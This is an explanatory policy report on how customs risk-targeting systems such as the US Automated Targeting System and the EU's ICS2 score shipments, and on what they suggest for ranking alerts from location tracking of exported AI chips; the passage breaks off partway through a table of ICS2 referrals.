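# Customs risk targeting as a model for ranking alerts from AI chip tracking

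## What is a chip-tracking alert, and why would alerts need ranking?

A chip-tracking alert is a notice that a tracked AI chip, or a group of chips at one site, seems out of place, has stopped reporting or has sent inconsistent data. Many alerts would have harmless causes, and an authority tracking exported chips would have too few inspectors to check them all, so officials would have to decide which to look into first. Customs authorities have a similar shortage because they handle far more cargo than they can open. They use risk targeting, which scores shipments from the data that traders and carriers file, to choose the few that officers will examine. No published system ranks chip-tracking alerts this way, so any lesson that carries over from cargo to chips is an inference.

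### Export controls and diversion

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to China and other countries of concern. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces these controls, mainly by requiring exporters to obtain licences. On 16 November 2026, BIS extended the controls with a rule that requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would send the chips elsewhere.

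Diversion is the onward movement of a chip to a place or user that the export rules do not allow. The structure of the trade makes diversion easy to hide. American companies design most AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so US law enforcement has little chance to see a diverted shipment. The designers also seldom sell to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

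Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and vanishes. The loads range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

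Nobody knows how much AI computing power has been smuggled to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there through 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Indictments and investigative reporting already point to nearly 300,000, so the bottom of the range roughly matches the reported smuggling, and anything above that is based on modelling.

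BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures to look for diversion. It also carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that an exported item is in the declared location and being used as declared. These methods have led to prosecutions. Feldgoise thinks that no enforcement system could stop smuggling completely and that the realistic aim is to break up the large rings. Location data would give BIS one more source of leads.

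### How a ping limits a chip's location

Ping-based location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with its own cryptographic key, which proves which chip answered. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

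This gives only a maximum distance. Roundabout cables, congestion and the chip's own computing time all lengthen the delay, so a chip that takes 10 milliseconds to reply may be in the next building. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the approved site is in Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hong Kong, but a 30-millisecond reply could have come from Hong Kong or from Malaysia over a bad connection. More landmarks help, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance from each of them. A quick reply to a landmark in the wrong country is much stronger evidence that the chip is away from its approved site than a slow reply to a landmark in the right country.

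The same physics makes the method hard to cheat, because a smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it. Short of stealing the chip's key, there is no easy way to make a distant chip look close. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates the technique as much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

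A ping does not show who is using the chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and on what the user does with it. If an unapproved customer takes over an approved data centre without moving the chips, every chip will still pass its location checks.

### Three kinds of alert

An out-of-place alert arises when a chip responds, but the timing of its response does not fit the approved site. The worrying explanation is that the chip has been moved across a border. There are also innocent explanations. The owner may have moved some servers to another of its own data centres and filed the paperwork late, or a network provider may have sent the traffic by a longer path, making the chip seem too far from the usual landmark.

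A silent chip is one that no longer answers location checks. A smuggler can silence a chip simply by unplugging a network cable. Any chip also goes silent in a crate or warehouse, during a power cut, or after a hardware failure. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so chips there may never answer a ping from outside. The fault can also lie with the landmark servers. In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that attackers could knock these servers offline by flooding them with traffic. Such an attack would silence many honest sites at once.

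Inconsistent data means that the records contradict each other. Reply times may swing widely from day to day, one chip's identity may turn up at two sites, or an owner may certify 512 chips when only 480 respond. Tampering can cause such contradictions. Dalton mentions deliberate manipulation of network delays and the possibility that smugglers will put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. But a repair crew that swaps out faulty boards without updating the inventory produces much the same contradictions.

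### What CSET concluded about pings and inspections

In October 2026 CSET published the most detailed comparison so far of ways to check where a chip is. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management software, and geolocation methods including satellite positioning, estimates from network layout, and pings. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

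The researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is a strong result within the model because it doesn't depend on one favourable choice of assumptions. But the detections are modelled, the true number of diverted chips is unknown, and no government has yet run such a system against smugglers who were trying to beat it.

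Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that physical inspections remain useful for follow-up. CSET's summary of the cost study recommends a ping system supplemented by small numbers of physical inspections. The pings would produce leads and the inspections would settle them. Because inspections would be limited, someone would have to choose which leads to follow up.

### The Chip Security Act

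The Chip Security Act would create such a system in US law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The rewritten text would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the 2025 version had set a deadline of 180 days.

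The term "mechanism" covers periodic on-site audits at the approved destination, ping-based location verification through trusted landmark servers, and periodic attestations. In an attestation, a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, certifies that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce would choose among these mechanisms. The version that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let Commerce vary the choice by region and by company. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or a physical change to the hardware.

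Companies would hold most of the location data. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, companies would receive the data under the 2025 version and notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Commerce could choose to keep its own record of each chip's location and current end-user, and could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chips to supply the information. Rehman argues that Commerce should be required to keep this record.

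The number of alerts officials receive would depend mostly on the wording of the duty to report to BIS. Under the March text, Commerce's final rule must include a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This is a much lower bar than credible evidence of diversion, because a chip that is still not responding after the repair period would have to be reported even with no sign of wrongdoing. Huizenga's June text is looser. It says the rule "may include" such a duty and leaves Commerce to work out which companies would have to report.

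Congress has been advancing the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, covered the July effort to add it to the package with two other export-control measures aimed at China. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval outstanding. On 4 December the text of the package was due within days, but the act was not yet law, and it was unclear which version of the reporting duty the package would contain.

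The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster responded in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), that Nvidia's own representatives had told him during technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account alone. A later Nvidia announcement lends it some support. On 30 November, as Faisal reports, the company said that foreign "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) would have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can keep track of chips so that the US government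 can audit them. The announcement shows that tracking is commercially possible, but not that it would withstand a determined smuggler, because this kind of software looks closer to the inventory tools that CSET rated lower on security than to a ping system.

Dalton, at R Street, objects that a ping system would open a network path to the protected part of the chip that holds its keys, which he thinks would expose the data that part is meant to guard. The bill's June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it leaves Commerce to settle the engineering question of whether a given design does so.

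### How many alerts would be real

Suppose the system exists and works well. In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 sites abroad have tracked chips, and 20 of them divert chips. The system flags 90% of the sites that divert chips and 2% of those that do not.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are real violations, before any scoring | 20 of 10,000, or 0.2% |
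| True positive rate | Share of real violations that the system flags | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent cases that the system flags | 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are real violations | about 8% |

The first three are assumptions, and precision follows from them. Of the 20 diverting sites the system flags 18 and misses two. Of the 9,980 innocent sites it flags 2%, which is about 200. That makes about 218 alerts, 18 of them real, and 18 ÷ 218 is about 8%. In general, with base rate *B*, true positive rate *T* and false positive rate *F*:

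precision = (*T* × *B*) ÷ (*T* × *B* + *F* × (1 − *B*))

Catching all 20 diverting sites would raise precision only to about 9%, because the 200 false alerts would remain. Halving the false positive rate to 1% would raise it to about 15%. The base rate matters most. With 200 diverting sites instead of 20, the same system would have a precision of about 48%. For real chips, the base rate is also the least certain of these figures, and the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. An authority could therefore know its pings' detection and false positive rates exactly and still not know what share of its alerts were real.

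BIS would also have few people to investigate alerts. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March text would add work for about ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. It bases this on writing regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports to Congress, and does not list following up alerts. In the invented example, officials checking the 218 alerts in order of arrival would go through about twelve for every diverting site they found.

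## How does the US Automated Targeting System score a shipment?

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses its Automated Targeting System to gather the data that carriers and importers file on each shipment and check it against a set of written rules. The system adds points for every rule that the shipment triggers. The total places the shipment in a low, medium or high risk band, which determines what officers have to do next. CBP introduced the system in 1999 and also uses it to check travellers, but only cargo and the vehicles and vessels that carry it receive scores.

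CBP scores every shipment but examines few of them, either by making an X-ray or gamma-ray image of the container's contents or by inspecting them physically. Most of what outsiders know about the scoring comes from auditors. The fullest account is *Supply Chain Security* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff visited six targeting units, which covered ports that received about 60% of the country's sea shipments. The audit is old, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, stated in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) that its rules process had not changed since its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2012).

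### What carriers and importers file

In this invented example, which follows the real filing rules, a factory in Vietnam is sending a container of garden furniture to a retailer in California. A ship will load the container at Haiphong at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

The carrier must send CBP its cargo manifest electronically by 6 p.m. on Thursday. The manifest is a collection of bills of lading, the documents in which a carrier describes the goods and the voyage. The deadline comes from the 24-hour rule, which dates from 2002 and gives officers a day to look at the data while the container is still on the dock in Vietnam. Bulk cargo such as grain or oil has a later deadline, 24 hours before arrival.

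A second rule, in force since January 2009, goes by the nickname "10+2" because it requires ten pieces of information from the importer and two from the carrier. It grew out of a 2006 port security law. Under the U.S. Code's *Automated Targeting System* provision, DHS must obtain data on how cargo moves through the supply chain and analyse the data to find high-risk shipments. The importer's ten items, generally due by the same Thursday deadline, are:

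- the seller
- the buyer
- the importer's identification number
- the consignee's identification number
- the manufacturer or supplier
- the party that will take delivery
- the country of origin
- the commodity code
- the place where workers packed the container
- the consolidator, the firm that packed it or arranged the packing

The carrier submits its two items later. One is the stow plan, which shows the position of every container on the ship and is generally due within 48 hours of the ship's departure from its last foreign port. The other is a series of container status messages, which report events such as loading and unloading and whether a container is full or empty. According to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), each message is due within 24 hours after the carrier enters the event in its own tracking system.

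An undeclared container has no score because the system has no data about it. Officers can find such containers by comparing the ship's stow plan with the manifest. Coast Guard staff at the National Targeting Center, CBP's central screening office in Virginia, told GAO that they often find undeclared containers and alert the port, since they don't know what is inside. If a filing is missing, CBP can hold the cargo at the port and claim between $5,000 and $50,000 for each violation, whatever else it knows about the shipment. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017), importers filed the ten items for about 95% of US-bound shipments in 2012 and 99% in 2015.

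The requirement to send status messages has been harder to enforce. CBP has no access to carriers' private tracking systems, so it does not know how many messages it should receive or what share is missing. An authority looking for chips that fail to report would have the same problem unless it had a full list of the chips that should be reporting.

### Records that the filings meet

The system merges the manifest and the importer's filing into a single record and compares it with law enforcement and intelligence data. DHS lists dozens of sources, including the government's terrorist watchlist, outstanding warrants, CBP's seizure records, and export and import filings. The system keeps copies of some of these databases and searches others, such as those of commercial data brokers, without copying them. If a person on the shipping documents has an earlier violation, the match counts towards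 the shipment's score.

The Automated Targeting System scores shipments rather than containers. A shipment is one lot of goods from one shipper to one recipient. Officers who target a shipment may end up examining a whole container if it also holds other shipments, and they may open only some of the containers if the shipment fills several.

### Strategic and tactical rules

CBP uses two types of rule. Strategic rules look for general threats, or for relationships between pieces of data within or across records. For example, a rule that checks whether the declared country of origin fits the ship's route would be strategic. CBP tests these rules repeatedly before it relies on them. Tactical rules are based on specific intelligence and usually look for a particular entry in a particular field, such as the address of a warehouse that informants have linked to a smuggler. CBP can generally change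 these quickly enough to act on a new tip.

Tactical and strategic rules probably differ in how long they stay useful, as well as in speed. A smuggler can defeat a tactical rule by renting another warehouse. Giving up an unusual route may be harder, so a strategic rule about routes should last longer, but it will also flag a larger number of honest traders who use that route.

According to DHS, the patterns behind the rules come from officers' experience, analysis of suspicious trends, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence. In its response to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), CBP described five kinds of risk factor: familiarity, routing and addresses, violation history, intelligence, and high-risk commodities. CBP also maintains a model that sorts countries into tiers by national security threat. Before a major revision, CBP invites targeting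 officers from the ports to a conference to discuss which rules to add, drop or change. Headquarters then decides, and it may reject a change that would help one port but cause problems at the others. Some rules apply only to a single port or region. In 2007, CBP made 22 rule changes and switched off several rules.

### Adding up the score

A weight set is a group of rules in which each rule is worth a number of points. The system uses a maritime national security weight set for sea cargo, which contains both strategic and tactical rules. If a rule detects a possible threat in the shipment's data, the rule "fires" and its points go into the total. If it does not fire, it adds nothing. For a weight set with *n* rules, the score *S* is:

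*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *w* is a rule's weight, and *x* is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it does not.

This example uses invented rules, weights and cut-offs. The weight set has only five rules, and a score below 50 is low, 50 to 99 is medium, and 100 or more is high. The garden furniture might then score as follows.

| Rule | Type | Weight | Fires? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
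| The filing lacks the consignee's address | Strategic | 25 | Yes | 25 |
| The importer has never bought from this supplier | Strategic | 15 | Yes | 15 |
| The ship's route is unusual for these goods | Strategic | 30 | Yes | 30 |
| A party to the shipment has an earlier customs violation | Strategic | 60 | No | 0 |
| The supplier's address matches one in a recent smuggling tip | Tactical | 45 | Yes | 45 |
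| **Total** | | | | **115 (high)** |

Together, the four rules take this shipment past 100, into the high-risk band. The tip alone would leave it at 45, in the low band, and the other three rules without the tip would bring it to 70, in the medium band. The score can change as new data arrive. If the retailer adds the missing address to its filing, the first rule no longer applies and the total falls to 90, which is medium. CBP told the Inspector General that the 10+2 data would help steady the scores as shipments move through the supply chain.

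Adding points lets officers see where a score came from. They can look up which rules fired, because the system keeps that list with the result. An officer who sees that 25 of the 115 points come from a missing address knows what to check first.

Adding points also has a weakness, because it treats each rule as separate evidence when several may have the same cause. A small retailer that is new to importing may fill in the forms badly, buy from an unfamiliar supplier and use a cheap, roundabout shipping service. In the example, that would add up to 70 points, all from the retailer's innocent inexperience. CBP can avoid some of this by writing a rule for the combination, since strategic rules can test how several data fields relate to one another, but someone has to notice the overlap first.

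A shipment with 115 points ranks above one with 90, but the score does not give the probability that either carries anything illegal. To estimate that probability, CBP would have to examine many shipments with the same score and find out what share carry something illegal. GAO found in 2012 that CBP had not done enough to measure how well its scores worked.

The real rules, weights and cut-offs are secret. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) leaves out the details of the system's risk assessments because CBP considers them sensitive, and the 2012 audit has similar gaps. The likely reason is that a smuggler who knew a missing address added 25 points to a shipment's risk score would supply an address. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from checking whether a particular weight makes sense.

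### How trusted traders get lower scores

The system gives lower scores to shipments from members of the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary programme begun in November 2001 for importers, carriers, customs brokers and other firms in the supply chain. Members agree to meet CBP's security standards, such as rules on sealing containers, and to let CBP check that they do. In return they face fewer examinations, partly because of the lower scores.

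The U.S. Code sets out three tiers. Tier 1 companies must pass a background investigation and a document review, which CBP should finish within 90 days if practicable. CBP may then lower their scores by up to 20% of the high-risk threshold. For Tier 2, CBP must also confirm the company's security measures, including by visiting sites abroad, and members receive reduced scores. Tier 3 companies exceed the Tier 2 guidelines and can receive a further reduction. The law does not specify the size of the reductions for Tiers 2 and 3.

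The Tier 1 limit is a fixed number of points, whatever the shipment's score. With the invented threshold of 100, the largest cut is 20 points. If the furniture retailer were a Tier 1 member, its shipment's score could drop from 115 to 95, which would move it from the high band to the medium band. If the earlier-violation rule had also fired, the score would have been 175, and the same cut would have left it at 155, still in the high band. Membership can therefore move a shipment out of the high band only if its score is close to the threshold.

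Members accounted for more than 51% of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, so these reductions affect a great deal of trade. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) found that about 480 members, or 4%, had been involved in a security incident such as drug smuggling in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Their roughly 2,200 incidents made up about 1% of those CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain. This share may be low partly because CBP opens fewer of members' containers and so finds less in them. CBP's data are also incomplete, for example on incidents that members reported themselves.

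CBP can suspend or expel members, and must do so if they knowingly give it false information during a security check. GAO found that CBP did not investigate incidents or punish members consistently. In one case CBP took no action after an incident in 2021, and the member was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. Lower scores for trusted companies become less reliable when CBP fails to withdraw that trust.

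### What each band requires

CBP policy ties each band to a minimum response:

| Band | What officers must do | What remains up to them |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No required review | They may choose the shipment for examination |
| Medium | Review the shipment's data | They may examine it or let it go |
| High | Review the data and hold the shipment for examination | They may release it if research explains the risk, with stated reasons for any waiver |

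Port officers normally place holds, but DHS reported in 2017 that in some places the system automatically holds a shipment when its score passes a threshold.

The furniture, at 115 points, is in the high band, and CBP has several chances to act on it. The first comes before the ship leaves, because CBP posts officers at foreign ports in its Container Security Initiative. The initiative had 61 ports in September 2024, and as of April 2022 its ports handled 72% of US-bound cargo by volume. If Haiphong took part, the officers there could ask Vietnamese customs to scan the container, and to open it if the scan looked wrong. If the Vietnamese authorities refused, the officers could issue a "do not load" order or mark the container for examination on arrival. Officers at US ports can also seek a "do not load" order, which needs approval from the National Targeting Center.

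While the container is at sea, officers keep reviewing its data and may add it to the examination list or remove it. When a high-risk container arrives in California, it goes through a scanner. If the image shows something that doesn't match the declared garden furniture, officers can send the container to an examination station, where they unload and search it. If they find contraband, they seize it. Otherwise, they release the cargo.

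Officers can waive the examination of a high-risk shipment, but CBP policy allows this "only when based upon articulable reasons". The Inspector General's audit checked whether CBP had kept evidence of its examinations and waivers for a random sample of 391 high-risk shipments that arrived at seven ports between October 2006 and March 2008. For 57 of them, about 15%, CBP could not produce any record, such as a log, scan image or note, to show that officers had examined the shipment or properly waived the examination. CBP blamed corrupted software, images it could not retrieve, and officers who had failed to record their work.

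Of the 57 cases, 48 dated from before May 2007, when CBP tightened its policy, so the practice seems to have improved. The audit tested CBP's record-keeping, not the quality of its inspections, and the missing paperwork does not prove that dangerous cargo got through. But without that paperwork, in about one case in seven, nobody could check later whether the officer had been right to let the shipment go. CBP agreed to introduce a standard waiver form signed by the approving official.

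### What officers add to the score

Officers at all six units told GAO that they started with the score but based their decisions on further research. They can query the system for shipments that share a feature, such as a commodity or country of origin. They can also record their conclusions about a shipment in notes that colleagues at other ports can read, and a marker shows whether someone has already reviewed the data.

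Five of the six units ran queries to make sure that someone reviewed every shipment before it arrived, including those in the low band. One unit ran a query for each incoming ship. Five of the six also ran extra searches after finishing their assigned work, sometimes to look for drugs instead of terrorist threats. Staff at the National Targeting Center run nationwide queries every day. If intelligence suggests that someone is hiding a weapon in a container, they can look for matching shipments at every port at once.

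Officers also look outside the system, searching the web for a company or its address and using a commercial database of public and proprietary records to look up a business's premises, managers and assets. A State Department database gives them visa and passport details for foreigners involved in a shipment. For the furniture shipment, an officer might find that the supplier had recently moved into a building that an unrelated smuggler had left, which would explain the match with the tip.

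An officer's research can raise or lower a shipment's priority. The officer may choose a shipment scored as low-risk because it resembles a recent seizure at the same port, or decide that a medium score came from a typing mistake. Officers at one unit liked the system but worried that more automation would mean less use of their knowledge of their own port's cargo. Their concern is plausible, since a rule written in Washington is unlikely to reflect everything about the traffic at each port. But GAO's evidence here is what officers told its auditors about their own judgement, which does not show that their changes to the system's ranking were right more often than wrong.

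### How much cargo CBP scores and scans

The Inspector General's auditors obtained data on nearly 21 million shipments from their sample period. Of these, 362,179 (1.7%) scored above the high-risk threshold, which is about 20,000 a month.

About 13.4 million containers arrived at US seaports in fiscal year 2011, and CBP scanned 4.13% of them, or roughly 550,000, which was above its goal of 3.80%. Some were scanned because they scored high and others because officers chose them for other reasons. Ports also scanned some regardless of risk, for example by taking every seventh container off a ship. CBP also has a separate programme that chooses shipments at random.

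Changes to the rules can unintentionally alter this workload. CBP missed its scanning target in fiscal year 2008. DHS explained that updated rules had put fewer shipments in the high-risk band and that officers had not selected enough additional shipments to make up the difference. CBP then planned more discretionary examinations and beat its target in each of the next three years.

These figures are for image scans. Nearly all containers, about 99% in 2012, also pass through radiation monitors before they leave the port, but these monitors cannot find drugs or smuggled electronics. In 2007 Congress ordered DHS to have every US-bound container both imaged and checked for radiation at the foreign port by July 2012. In May 2012 DHS postponed the deadline by two years, and GAO doubted the goal was feasible.

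The 4.13% rate from 2011 has no clear modern counterpart. About 12.1 million containers arrived by sea in 2015. According to GAO's *U.S. Ports of Entry* (2026), more than 88,500 truck, rail and sea containers entered the country each day in fiscal year 2024, or about 32 million a year. Sabatino (2026), in testimony to the House on behalf of CBP, reported that officers scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and other conveyances with large machines in fiscal year 2025. These two figures cannot be combined into a rate because the scans include vehicles at land crossings that do not carry containers. In September 2025 GAO reported that CBP had not clearly defined or reported its results for the rate of inspection with this equipment.

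### How the system treats exports

The Automated Targeting System also scores cargo leaving the United States, by sorting the information that exporters file electronically and comparing it with rules. It checks the description of the goods and the people on the export documents. DHS says officers are looking for things such as breaches of US sanctions, smuggled cash, illegal drugs and other contraband. Officers can record what they find when they examine an outbound shipment, create their own rules to follow shipments, and keep a list of entities to watch.

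DHS writes much less about exports than about imports. It does not mention automatic holds for exports, and it gives no figures for how many exports score high or how many exports officers examine. Results from individual ports are a little more concrete. HSToday's *CBP’s Baltimore Field Office Recovered 307 Stolen Vehicles Being Exported Overseas* credits the office's results in fiscal year 2025 to a mix of data analysis, intelligence, scans of export containers and officers' expertise. It does not show how many of the 307 vehicles officers found because of a score. Stolen cars are also easier to target than most contraband, since each has an identification number and the system can check an insurance industry database of stolen vehicles.

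An AI chip with its own cryptographic key is at least as easy to identify as a car. But the export module can score only shipments that leave the United States, so it would miss a chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China.

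## How does the EU's Import Control System 2 pick out risky consignments?

The EU's Import Control System 2 (ICS2) collects data on goods before they reach the EU and automatically checks it against risk criteria. A customs analyst reviews any match and can ask the trader for more information, order air cargo to be screened, or forbid a carrier to load the goods. ICS2 covers the EU countries, Northern Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. Each country's customs service analyses the consignments that first enter through its territory, using both shared criteria and its own.

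### The entry summary declaration

Traders must file an entry summary declaration for all goods travelling to or through the EU. It contains safety and security data and is separate from the declaration an importer makes to pay duty. The main fields are:

- the consignor and consignee (sender and recipient), and the seller and buyer, with addresses and identification numbers
- a description of the goods and their commodity code
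- the weight, and the number and type of packages
- the countries on the route, and the places of loading, unloading and delivery
- the container number, if there is one, and the numbers of the transport documents

Often no single company has all this information. An airline may carry a pallet on which a freight forwarder has packed the goods of thirty customers. The airline's "master" waybill may list only the forwarder as sender, while the forwarder's "house" waybills list the thirty real senders. The airline therefore files the data about the flight and the forwarder files the data about each consignment. ICS2 combines the two so that customs officers can assess the real senders instead of only the forwarder. Postal operators file the details of the parcels they send. An express company that flies its own parcels may be able to file everything itself.

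The deadline depends on the transport:

| Transport | When the data are due |
|---|---|
| Air | A minimum set before loading. The full declaration by take-off for flights under four hours, and otherwise four hours before arrival |
| Sea containers on long routes | 24 hours before loading at the foreign port |
| Bulk cargo by sea | Four hours before arrival |
| Short sea routes, such as across the Baltic | Two hours before arrival |
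| Rail | One or two hours before arrival, depending on the length of the journey |
| Road | One hour before arrival |

The deadline for containers is the same as under the American 24-hour rule. For a lorry, customs may get only an hour's notice, and by then the goods have usually already set out.

### How stop words block vague descriptions

ICS2 can automatically reject a declaration if its description of the goods is too vague. The European Commission publishes a list of "stop words" for this purpose. According to Finnish Customs' *ICS2 safety and security declarations on entry* (2026), a description cannot consist only of terms such as "General goods", "Gifts", "Spare parts" or "Garments". The list applies in every ICS2 country and to every type of filing, and it covers both singular and plural forms.

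The European Commission updated its list of stop words and phrases several times in 2026. According to its *Introduction of Stop Words/Phrases in the Common Repository*, it added "aid products", "item", "headwear", "N/A" and "miscellaneous" on 2 February, and "as loaded" and "as received" on 4 May. A further version took effect on 3 August. The February additions also included the misspellings "miscelaneous" and "comercial", which suggests that ICS2 compares text with fixed phrases and does not interpret it.

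The *EU ICS2 Alert* (2025) from FIATA, the international federation of freight forwarders, reported that the Commission had marked some words on the list as active and others as temporarily disabled, so not every word has always led to a rejection. If a filing fails, the trader gets an error message and has to refile with a better description.

This filter improves the data that later checks depend on. An analyst can judge whether "perfume" is an odd thing for a machine-tool company to send, but can't judge "gifts". The filter doesn't catch false descriptions that are specific. In 2025 Dutch customs officers seized almost 7.9 million untaxed cigarettes disguised as disposable bowls, and "disposable bowls" would be specific enough to pass.

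### The order of the risk analysis

Air cargo goes through two rounds of analysis. For the first, before loading, customs needs only the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, a description of the goods, the number of packages, the weight and the waybill number. In this round, analysts look only for threats to the aircraft, such as a bomb in a parcel.

The pre-arrival round begins when the declaration is complete and customs has finished the pre-loading check on every consignment in it. Analysts look for a much wider range of threats than in the pre-loading check, including weapons, drugs, unsafe products, counterfeit medicines and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses). Goods arriving by sea, road or rail go through this round only. For sea containers on long routes, this round still takes place before loading because the full declaration is due so early.

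The country of first entry is responsible for the analysis, even if the goods are going elsewhere. For example, Dutch customs would analyse a container that lands at Rotterdam on its way to Vienna. Other countries concerned can add recommendations. If the Dutch analyst passes on an Austrian question, ICS2 can send the trader's answer to both customs services.

The analysis starts with an automated check. If this produces one or more "risk hits", an analyst examines them by hand and decides whether to ask the trader for more information. Otherwise, no analyst needs to be involved. In its *ICS2 Pre-arrival referral guidance* (2024), the Commission's customs department, DG TAXUD, expected the large majority of cases to end automatically.

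The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2447* (2015) requires customs to finish its risk analysis within 24 hours for containers on long sea routes. If the analysis shows a threat that needs immediate action, the customs office of first entry must act when the goods arrive. For less urgent risks, that office passes the results to the other offices on the route and can suggest where a check would work best.

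ICS2 then sends the carrier an "assessment complete" notice. The notice doesn't include the analysts' conclusions, and customs may already have decided to open the goods on arrival. Customs can later reopen the case if it receives new intelligence, and the trader then has to respond as before.

### Common and national criteria

The automated check uses common EU-wide risk criteria alongside criteria that each country sets. The Commission and the member countries agree the common criteria as part of the EU's Customs Risk Management Framework, which is meant to ensure the same level of control at all EU borders. If one port were easier to get through than the others, smugglers could use it and then move the goods freely inside the EU. The European Commission's *Customs risk management* describes another part of the framework, a system dating from 2005 that customs services use to share information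 about risks. If Spanish officers found cocaine behind a false wall in a refrigerated container, they could use the system to warn the other countries.

The Commission publishes the purpose and legal form of the common risk criteria. Each criterion must describe the risk, the indicators officers should use to select goods or companies, the kind of control to carry out and how long to continue it. The indicators are confidential, so outsiders cannot see which routes, companies or combinations of data lead to a hit, much as they cannot see the rules and weights in the US system.

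Much more is public about the questions that follow a hit. DG TAXUD publishes dozens of standard request codes, and a request for additional information must point to the field that prompted it. This helps honest traders correct mistakes quickly, but a smuggler could also send a few harmless consignments with small oddities to find out which oddities attract questions. The published material does not show whether anyone has tried this.

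### What the trader must do under each referral

A referral is a formal request from customs to the trader or carrier. ICS2 has three kinds:

| Referral | When customs uses it | What the trader or carrier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The data are too thin or too poor to assess the risk | Answer the question, send documents or correct the declaration |
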